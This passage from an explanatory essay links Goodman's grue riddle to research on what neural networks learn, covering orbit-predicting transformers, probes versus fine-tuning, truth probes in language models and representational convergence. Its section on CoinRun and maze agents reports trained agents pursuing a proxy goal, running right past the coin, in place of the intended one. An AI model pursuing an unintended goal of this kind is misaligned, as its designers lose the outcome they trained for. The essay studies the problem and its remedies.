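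The networks therefore moved towards Lagrange's theory because of the coordinates they were given, and a network that could first convert velocity into momentum might have kept Hamilton's. Even then, the difference would be mild, since each formulation can be translated into the other. The researchers tried to rebuild each theory's terms from those of the trained networks and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, with 1 being perfect. For the fast spring, they could barely tell the theories apart, with an R² of 0.9999 for Lagrange and 0.9995 for Hamilton. For a double pendulum the gap was clear, at 0.97 for Lagrange and 0.73 for Hamilton.

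### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would use Newton's concepts on new problems. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

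In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network learns new tasks in terms of this state, or of any other state that a researcher proposes:

1. The researchers make up many small tasks in which the correct answer depends only on the state. For orbits they made 100 tasks of 100 examples each, and each answer was a weighted sum of the state's components.
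2. They train a fresh copy of the network on each task, a step called fine-tuning.
3. Every copy gives answers for the same new inputs.
4. The researchers check whether inputs with similar states tend to get similar answers from the copies, and inputs with different states different ones. For comparison, they do the same with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

The transformer did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

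Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. From five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, including

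F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)

The first of these is hardly a law. No planet in the simulations had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the formula gives 0.5403 for every planet at every distance. When no short formula fits well, this kind of search still returns one, and it returns a different one for each sample. These formulas are therefore better evidence that the network's force predictions followed no simple law than that the network had learned an alien physics. The oracle, given the same examples, led to Newton's law every time, so the examples were enough for a learner that already had the right variables.

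In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented. They mostly predicted the remaining values poorly. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

The probe is cleaner in the board game Othello, because two sequences of moves either lead to the same board or do not. A transformer trained on game records chose legal moves 99.9 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. Such boards can lead to different legal moves later in the game, so the network must keep information about them beyond their legal next moves, even if it used that information little in the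 new tasks.

However, Othello training evidently helped the network in a way the probe did not measure. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe, no worse than the trained one. But after both were fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the trained network was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent.

For orbits, the probe also favours one choice of variables. The answers in its tasks are weighted sums of positions, velocities and masses, which are simple functions of Newton's variables. The same functions are complicated when written in terms of the shape of the orbit's ellipse, so a learner that described orbits that way could fail the test even if its description could be fully translated into Newton's. The probe therefore tests the third standard rather than translatability.

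A network can arrive at Newton's law of gravitation if its designers give it a suitable structure. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network that learned from 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and their large moons. Unlike the transformer, this network had a separate component for computing the force between each pair of bodies. Symbolic regression on that component's output gave the correct formula.

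### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest assumptions one would have to build into a transformer for it to learn Newton's concepts. They identified three.

The first is spatial smoothness, meaning that nearby places should have similar representations. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Every bin began training with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, chosen to match a known quantity as closely as possible. The probes matched the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In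 a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of bins multiplied the unexplained variation by about 2.5, while doubling the data cut it by a little more than half.

Giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers removes this problem, but small errors then build up from one prediction to the next, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. To introduce the second assumption, stability, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for these errors. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

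Even so, the network did not become Newtonian until they added temporal locality, the assumption that the next position depends only on the immediate past. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough. If Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. The researchers therefore compared networks that could use the last 100 positions with networks that could use only the last two. They used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and for the quantities that describe an ellipse, namely the lengths of its two axes and a vector that points along the longer one:

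| Positions the network can use | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the one with the shorter memory calculates forces. The first network predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

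The formula above makes the Newtonian result a little less impressive, because it can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions. A network that stores the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one therefore contains something close to each component of the force, in a form that a linear probe can find. This doesn't explain why the probe also found the magnitude of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions.

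This experiment comes closer than any other here to reproducing the historical precedent. Two networks with the same basic design, trained on the same orbits, arrived at different sets of variables, and neither had learned from a physicist. But each description can be translated into the other. Given the strength of the star's gravity, an ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. The difference would matter on a new task. If a rocket pushed the planet, a Newtonian could go on calculating as before, but a Keplerian would have to wait for enough new positions to fit another ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Every planet in their data also circled the same star, so the experiment did not test whether a network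 would learn how force depends on the star's mass.

### Reading a network and retraining it

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raise a different objection to Vafa and colleagues. They argue that fine-tuning changes the very thing it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and, instead of retraining the network, froze it and fitted a linear probe to the internal numbers in its tenth layer. They then compared several methods of predicting the force in 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems:

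| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 |

The probe did twice as well on the network's internal numbers as on the raw positions, so the network had partly computed the force. After full fine-tuning, the traces of speed and distance in the deeper layers were weaker, while those of mass were unchanged. The predicted force on Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

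Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That fits Vafa and colleagues' test on our solar system, which has only one star. But in the experiment that produced the strange formulas, Vafa and colleagues used stars of between half and five times the Sun's mass. The replication may also have disrupted the network more than the original did. Its listed learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, was five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues had chosen for predicting the direction and strength of the force. Fine-tuning does not always destroy what a network has learned, since when Internò and colleagues applied both methods to networks trained on a turbulent gas, full fine-tuning did almost as well as the probe, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.83.

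Full fine-tuning can also hide a failure. On simulated supernovas, the networks predicted poorly, and the linear probe could barely recover the gas's energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but the retrained network had presumably learned about energy from the fine-tuning examples, so the higher score was little evidence of what the network had contained before.

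The claim that the frozen network contains Newton's law is harder to accept. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83 percent of the variation in the force, and for Venus the correlation was only about 0.4. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output included a 1/r² term but added an unexplained sine function to it. Two simpler formulas had no 1/r² term, and one of them, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. A linear probe also found the force in Liu and colleagues' Keplerian networks, with an R² of about 0.9, although those networks seemed to work by fitting ellipses. They would have passed this test too, so passing it shows that the force is available in a network but not that the network uses it.

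The two methods therefore measure different things, and both results can be right. The linear probe tests for translation, that is, whether a simple rule can turn the network's variables into forces. It also partly tests generalisation, because the rule had to work for unfamiliar solar systems, but the probe did the learning while the network stayed fixed. Fine-tuning tests what the network itself learns when all of its internal numbers can change. The first result is encouraging for someone who wants to read forces off a trained network, but the second is more relevant to predicting how the network will behave after further training.

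## 2022 to 2026: grue-like features in trained networks

A network trained on a narrow range of examples is in much the same position as someone who has examined emeralds only before t. Several rules fit all its data but disagree about cases outside it. Researchers can create this situation deliberately in a video game by making two rules agree throughout training and then changing the game so that they disagree.

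### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated varied levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" were equally good rules in every training level.

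When the researchers moved the coin, the networks generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so their skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. This is called goal misgeneralization.

A character running to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the number of coins collected understates the problem. In a repetition described in *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It kept moving past the coin instead of seeking it out.

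"Go to the right-hand end" is ambiguous, since it could mean moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the end wall. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The system also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two components had trained on the same levels but generalised in different ways, neither of which involved the coin.

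Unlike "grue", "move right" is an ordinary predicate, and arguably a simpler one than "reach the coin". Someone who saw only the training levels and the scores might also have guessed that the goal was to move right. That guess counts as a mistake only because the designers wanted something else. In another of the experiments, a network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Either choice would have fit the training data. In Quine's terms, this network's spacing of qualities evidently gave more weight to colour than to shape.

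### Training levels that separate the goals

An obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for a network to pursue coins placed anywhere. Those levels also fitted a more grue-like rule, "reach the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise go to the right-hand end". The network learned the simpler rule, which is evidence about its inductive bias.

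Some tasks need more exceptions than this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states the reason as a theorem. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the two goals require different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. A network with the wrong goal can play perfectly in the other levels and loses at most one point in each level where the required behaviour differs, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If training only gets the average to within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training may well produce that network.

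They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training produced mice that ran to the corner rather than to the cheese, unless at least about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it away from the dish in 1 percent of levels was enough for the mice to learn to go to the cheese.

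Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training mainly on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the network's score and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high regret will keep choosing levels that expose the mistake. They prove that if a network's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, it will score within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels. The methods they tried worked in the corner maze when the cheese was outside the corner in 1 percent of levels. The most flexible method, when given the exact best score for each level, worked with every nonzero proportion of such levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best scores, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests.

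These methods can prevent the mistake, but they do not solve Goodman's problem. They find levels where the two goals conflict and supply the correct reward there, much as one could decide between green and grue by digging up an emerald after t. *CoinRun* reports success with less information. Its ACE agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no rewards there, though those levels still contained evidence that the coin and the right-hand end could be in different places.

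Without such evidence, the result depends on the learner. Theorems from the 1980s guarantee good generalisation only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) points out that whether a learner succeeds under new conditions may depend on which hypotheses it favours by default, even if the data, the conditions and the set of possible hypotheses are fixed. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) explains that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner needs some preference among possible rules to generalise at all, so building one with no preferences would not avoid the problem.

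### A test for truth that any feature passes

If researchers could read a network's concepts from its internal numbers, they might not have to wait for the coin to move to find out which concept the network had learned. In language models, they would especially like to find what represents the truth of a statement, because a model can repeat a popular misconception even when it contains the correct information. They could train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but those labels reflect what people believe, which may differ from what the model represents.

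Collin Burns and colleagues therefore proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. Each question appears twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A probe assigns a probability of being true to each version, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, added up over all the questions:

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. Burns and colleagues expected that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

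In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies these conditions. For example, a probe for the feature "the question has an even number of words" can set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 for questions with an even number, and the reverse for the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so this probe gets a perfect score. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, shows how to turn any probe into a probe for any other feature without changing its score. The method replaces each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the two features disagree, in the same way that Goodman turned green into grue.

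The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe will learn such features. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether one would, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Methods that used no labels could usually separate the positive reviews from the negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. Two simpler methods sorted the prompts mainly by the added word. So did many of the 50 contrast-consistent probes, though these differed only in their random starting numbers.

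In a more realistic version, each prompt gave a character called Alice an opinion, again chosen at random, and the methods found her opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another version, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still predicted her answers for texts about companies.

In the first two experiments, plots of the model's internal numbers still showed some separation between positive and negative reviews, but the separation between the two random words or Alice's two opinions was stronger. These results suggest only that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent, not that the model lacked the right feature.

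### Truth, or truth except when Alice is speaking

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, suggested in an online discussion of these experiments that a language model that represents two features often also represents their exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. Samuel Marks found this hard to believe and tried to refute it, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that it held in every case he checked.

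Marks gave the model Llama-2-13B statements about which country a city is in. Each began with "Alice" or "Bob", and half contained "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. A weighted sum of those two features alone can classify only three of the four combinations correctly, or 75 percent of the statements. The model's activations must therefore contain something more, though it is hard to see what use this combination would be to the model.

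Goodman's predicates have the same form. Among stones that are either green or blue, "bleen" is the exclusive-or of "green" and "examined before t", and "grue" is its opposite. To see why this matters for probes, suppose someone wants a probe for truth but trains it only on statements that begin with "Bob":

| Statement | Begins with | True? | Exactly one of "true" and "begins with Alice"? | Used in training? |
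|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary is in Canada | Bob | yes | yes | yes |
| Kaifeng is in Mexico | Bob | no | no | yes |
| Bangkok is in Thailand | Alice | yes | no | no |
| Turin is in Norway | Alice | no | yes | no |

The third and fourth columns agree in both training rows and disagree in the other two. More of Bob's statements would not tell the two apart, because the columns agree on all of them.

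Which feature the probe follows depends on how strongly the model represents each one. Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let X be +1 or −1 for the exclusive-or. Suppose the model represents T with strength 1 and X with strength k, in perpendicular directions. A probe that fits the training data with the smallest possible weights will weight each direction in proportion to its strength, so its output is proportional to

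T + k²X

The probe's output is (1 + k²)T for Bob's statements, where X equals T, and (1 − k²)T for Alice's, where X equals −T. If k is 1, the output for Alice's statements is always zero, so the probe is useless on them. If k is 1/2, the output is 1.25T for Bob's statements and 0.75T for Alice's, which is smaller but still has the right sign.

In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" worked well on those beginning with "Bob", which suggests that the plain feature was stronger. A probe trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements with it. In that case the exclusive-or is an ordinary feature, because exactly one of "true" and "contains not" holds whenever the city is in the country mentioned. One can define truth using this match and "not", or the match using truth and "not", just as one can define green and grue from each other. A model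 might reasonably treat either as basic.

Later results were mixed. One participant in the discussion tested another model on product reviews and got over 90 percent accuracy for the single features but at most 75 percent for their exclusive-or. Marks found that the exclusive-or disappeared when he shuffled the model's weights, so the architecture alone did not seem to produce it. Another participant found exclusive-ors in small random networks, but only when the inputs repeated each feature many times. One proposed explanation is interference, in which a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can pick up the difference.

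*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows in a toy network how such combinations can arise without being needed. The network had 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, and learned to report for every pair whether both were on. Every neuron contributed to every answer, and a different weighted sum of the same neurons could give the exclusive-or of a pair instead. One can calculate from Newgas's simplified table of how the neurons respond to two inputs that a sum without a constant term recovers a single input using weights no larger than 4, while the exclusive-or needs a weight of about 13. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to favour the single input. Nobody has shown that Llama works this way, but if it does, that would explain how it could contain exclusive-ors that seldom mislead a probe.

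### Any network, any algorithm

Some researchers want to know which algorithm a network uses, as well as which features it represents. In a method called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm and a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, then test the match by changing those states. For example, the sentence "Ann and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ann". An algorithm for this task might have one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers take the part of the network's state that supposedly stores this variable while the network processes one sentence, and copy it into the network while it processes another. The proposed match passes the test if the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

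Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed in each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five conditions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with sentences.
- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer.
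- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the correct answers for the task.

The second condition ensures that each state identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect run the algorithm and compute its answer after an intervention. The third condition ensures that the map can then select a state that makes the network output that answer.

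Their experiments suggest that such maps can be found in practice. With a powerful enough map, they matched the algorithm for the names task almost perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. In another task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps fitted poorly in the network's third layer, while more powerful maps fitted almost perfectly in every layer and reached over 80 percent even for untrained networks. The researchers scored the maps on new examples, so the maps had not just memorised the old ones. However, an algorithm that copied the first item stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, apparently because even the most powerful map was too limited. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

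The result closely resembles Newman's objection, with reversible maps in place of relations, and the remedy is again to restrict which maps are allowed. But a match between a network and an algorithm still implies more than the number of states. The network has to give the right answers, and its own later layers have to turn the altered states into outputs. Researchers are also better placed than structural realists, because they can inspect every number in a network, measure how complicated a map is and test it on new inputs.

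Researchers still have to decide how complicated a map to allow. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but with powerful maps researchers can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to resolve it. Their own results suggest a partial answer, because the simplicity of the map distinguished trained networks from random ones. As training went on, simpler maps became enough, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

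*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. The lack of such large models gives some support for allowing only linear maps, but most researchers look with linear tools, so they might have missed non-linear cases.

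### Why networks often generalise as people do

Networks may not use grue-like features even when those features fit the data. The network that saw coins only in the last fifth of each level could have learned a rule with an exception, but it learned to pursue coins everywhere. Architecture may partly explain this. Many networks that process images apply the same small filters at every position, so a coin produces a similar response wherever it is. These networks therefore have a similarity spacing before training begins, and training then changes it.

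Language models also learn from human text, which records the predicates people have used, and Goodman thought that such a record was what made a predicate projectible. "Green" is common in ordinary text, while "grue" hardly ever appears outside philosophy, so learning to continue the text should lead a network to generalise as its writers would. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly regard networks trained on massive human data as valuable models of human thinking. Its own models of how people learn concepts consider only hypotheses that can be defined in clear English, so they start with human predicates. When models like these agree with people, the agreement is partly inherited, like Lorentz's agreement with Einstein.

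Even with broad data, networks can use predicates that people lack. A change almost invisible to a person can make a network misidentify a picture. Some of the features responsible for these errors are useful for prediction but incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects the errors with Goodman's problem and asks whether similar features help networks predict how proteins fold. If they do, they would be projectible predicates that people had failed to notice, and it would be wrong to compare them with "grue".

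Recent philosophical work still leaves a need to choose between predicates. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, start from a related problem that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may have been following a rule that matches addition for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Barman and colleagues conclude that a language model's success on a fixed set of examples cannot establish that it has grasped a rule. They propose testing whether the model can extend concepts to new domains through abstraction and recursion. Such tests could rule out many unintended rules, but any finite set of tests will leave others.

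In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) tries to make simplicity less dependent on language. Any theory can be written as Ξ = 0 by letting Ξ stand for everything in it, so counting assumptions is useless without some restriction. Scorzato allows only formulations whose basic quantities can be measured directly, with an ordinary margin of error. He offers this as an account of how scientists choose theories, not as a proof that the theories will keep working. The account would be hard to apply to a network, because one would have to decide what the network measures directly. If what it measures depends on its inputs, a network with unfamiliar sensors might have a different simplest theory from ours.

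## 2024 to 2026: do networks converge on each other and on us?

The networks that learned physics from simulated orbits arrived at different variables when their designs differed. Larger networks, trained on pictures and text from the internet, may instead converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known argument for this, proposes that networks with different aims, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner would work out from either what casts them. Huh and colleagues compare their idea with convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth.

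### Counting shared neighbours

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, its representation. Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items each one places close together, rather than number by number, because two networks' lists may differ in length and the same position may mean different things. For each item, they found the k items with the most similar lists in each network. The item's score is the share of those k neighbours that the two networks have in common, and the overall score is the average over all items.

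Suppose a collection consists of eight photographs with captions. Four show cars, a Fiat and a Volvo, each from the front and from the side. The other four show dogs, a spaniel and a terrier, each running and asleep. One network sees only the photographs and another reads only the captions. If k is 3 and both networks place every car nearest to the other three cars and every dog nearest to the other three dogs, the score is 1. If the picture network put one car among each dog's three neighbours, each dog would score 2/3, and the overall score would be

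(4 × 1 + 4 × 2/3)/8 = 5/6

Two networks with nothing in common would score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, which is 3/7 here.

The score depends heavily on the choice of k. With k at 1, the picture network might match the front of the Fiat with the front of the Volvo, while the caption network matches it with the side of the Fiat. If their matches also differ for every other item, the score is 0, though neither network has changed.

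Nearest neighbours are close to what Quine meant by a spacing of qualities. If someone taught both networks a new word using only the front view of the Fiat, the picture network would probably extend it first to the front of the Volvo, and the caption network to the side of the Fiat. The score is therefore a better guide to how networks will generalise than to whether we can translate between them. For example, multiplying one of a network's stored numbers by 100 is easy to undo but can change which items are neighbours.

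Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours counted for each of the 1,024 pictures. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

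### Why networks might converge

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) gives three reasons to expect networks to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the possibilities. If one representation is best, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep large ones from storing the same information in needlessly different ways.

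The first reason is good evidence that capable networks will contain much of the same information. The other two depend on assumptions that the history of physics makes doubtful. Van Fraassen's rival Newtonian theories are equally good at every task, so none is the best. Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it, as the example of the "grue" speakers showed. Two networks with similar designs may converge because they share a standard of simplicity, and a network with a very different design might not converge with them.

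Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealised world, in which each event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Let P(a, b) be the probability that events a and b occur close together in time, and let P(a) and P(b) be their separate probabilities. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. For these networks, the ideal similarity between a and b is, apart from a constant,

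log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information is log 4. They then appear together exactly as often in pictures as in captions, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the captions both learn the value log 4.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic reading of the result. It traces the agreement in this proof to the assumption that every kind of observation matches events one to one. The criticism is fair, because the assumption implies that pictures and captions contain the same information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real ones don't. A sentence about believing in freedom of speech has no obvious picture, and no description of a total eclipse contains everything a viewer sees. In such cases, they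 expected networks to converge only as far as the shared information allowed.

### Similarity that comes from size

Other measures compare all the similarities at once. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Each network gets a table of the similarity between every pair of items, and CKA measures how well the two tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks tend to get higher scores even if their representations are unrelated.

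Part of the problem is a network's width, or how many numbers it stores for each item. Long lists of random numbers are nearly at right angles, so each item is similar to almost nothing but itself. Two similarity tables made from such lists therefore look alike, even though they contain no information about the items. For n items and lists of d independent random numbers, the expected CKA score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, it is about 0.5 for lists of 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for lists of 8,192. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose numbers are far from independent, but it still grows with width.

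Depth inflates the scores too. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with two layers each allow four comparisons, while two with 128 layers each allow 16,384. The deeper pair will usually have a higher best score by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, so that nearly every picture has the wrong one, and calculate the best match again. They repeat this many times, for example 200, and find the score τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled collections exceed. If s is the original score, the corrected score is

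(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For instance, if the original score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17. A perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with network size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, which makes sense because the chance level for shared neighbours depends on k and n but not on width.

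They also found that the networks did not agree on the distances between neighbouring items. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging only on which items are near which. Two people might similarly agree on which towns are closest to theirs but not on how many miles away they are. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, which implies it, but it would still matter to the argument about AI because neighbours affect how a learner extends a new word.

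### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are roughly the nearest 1 percent, which is not very near. In so small a collection, the closest match for a photograph of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available.

Suppose the collection of cars and dogs grows to 25 cars, of five makes seen from five angles, and 25 dogs, of five breeds in five poses. If k is still 3, the picture network can fill a car's three places with cars seen from the same angle, and the caption network can fill them with cars of the same make. The score then falls from 1 to 0. Raising k to 24 returns the score to 1, because each network lists all the other cars.

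Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found much the same pattern in real networks. They compared DINOv2, a vision network, with the language model OpenLlama:

| Number of items | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the larger collection, the two networks shared on average less than 1 percent of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. But two vision networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. When the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1 percent of the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable, but for 15 million items this means comparing the nearest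 150,000.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results is coarse. They seem right, since the earlier experiments used too few items to tell whether the agreement was any finer. They also tested 55 language models, including many newer ones, and found that the newer models did not continue the trend of matching vision models more closely as reasoning test results improved. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

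Some of the disagreement might come from short captions. A language model can't sort cars by angle if the captions don't mention which way each car is facing. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. With these longer captions, vision and language networks agreed only 51 to 58 percent as much as two vision networks did, on a measure that compares the order of all the distances.

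They interpret this as agreement about broad categories and disagreement about the details within them. But one of their results doesn't fit this interpretation well. When they compared only pictures in the same category, the agreement between vision and language networks was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision networks, a higher percentage than for all the pictures together. The networks may therefore differ more in how they relate categories to each other than this interpretation suggests.

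None of this rules out a translation between the two kinds of network. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a single linear map from a vision network into a language model let the combined system describe pictures and answer questions about them. Koepke and colleagues themselves compare the two kinds of network to differently organised maps. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species has its own perceived world, made up largely of warmth for a tick and of echoes for a bat.

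### The same world or the same internet

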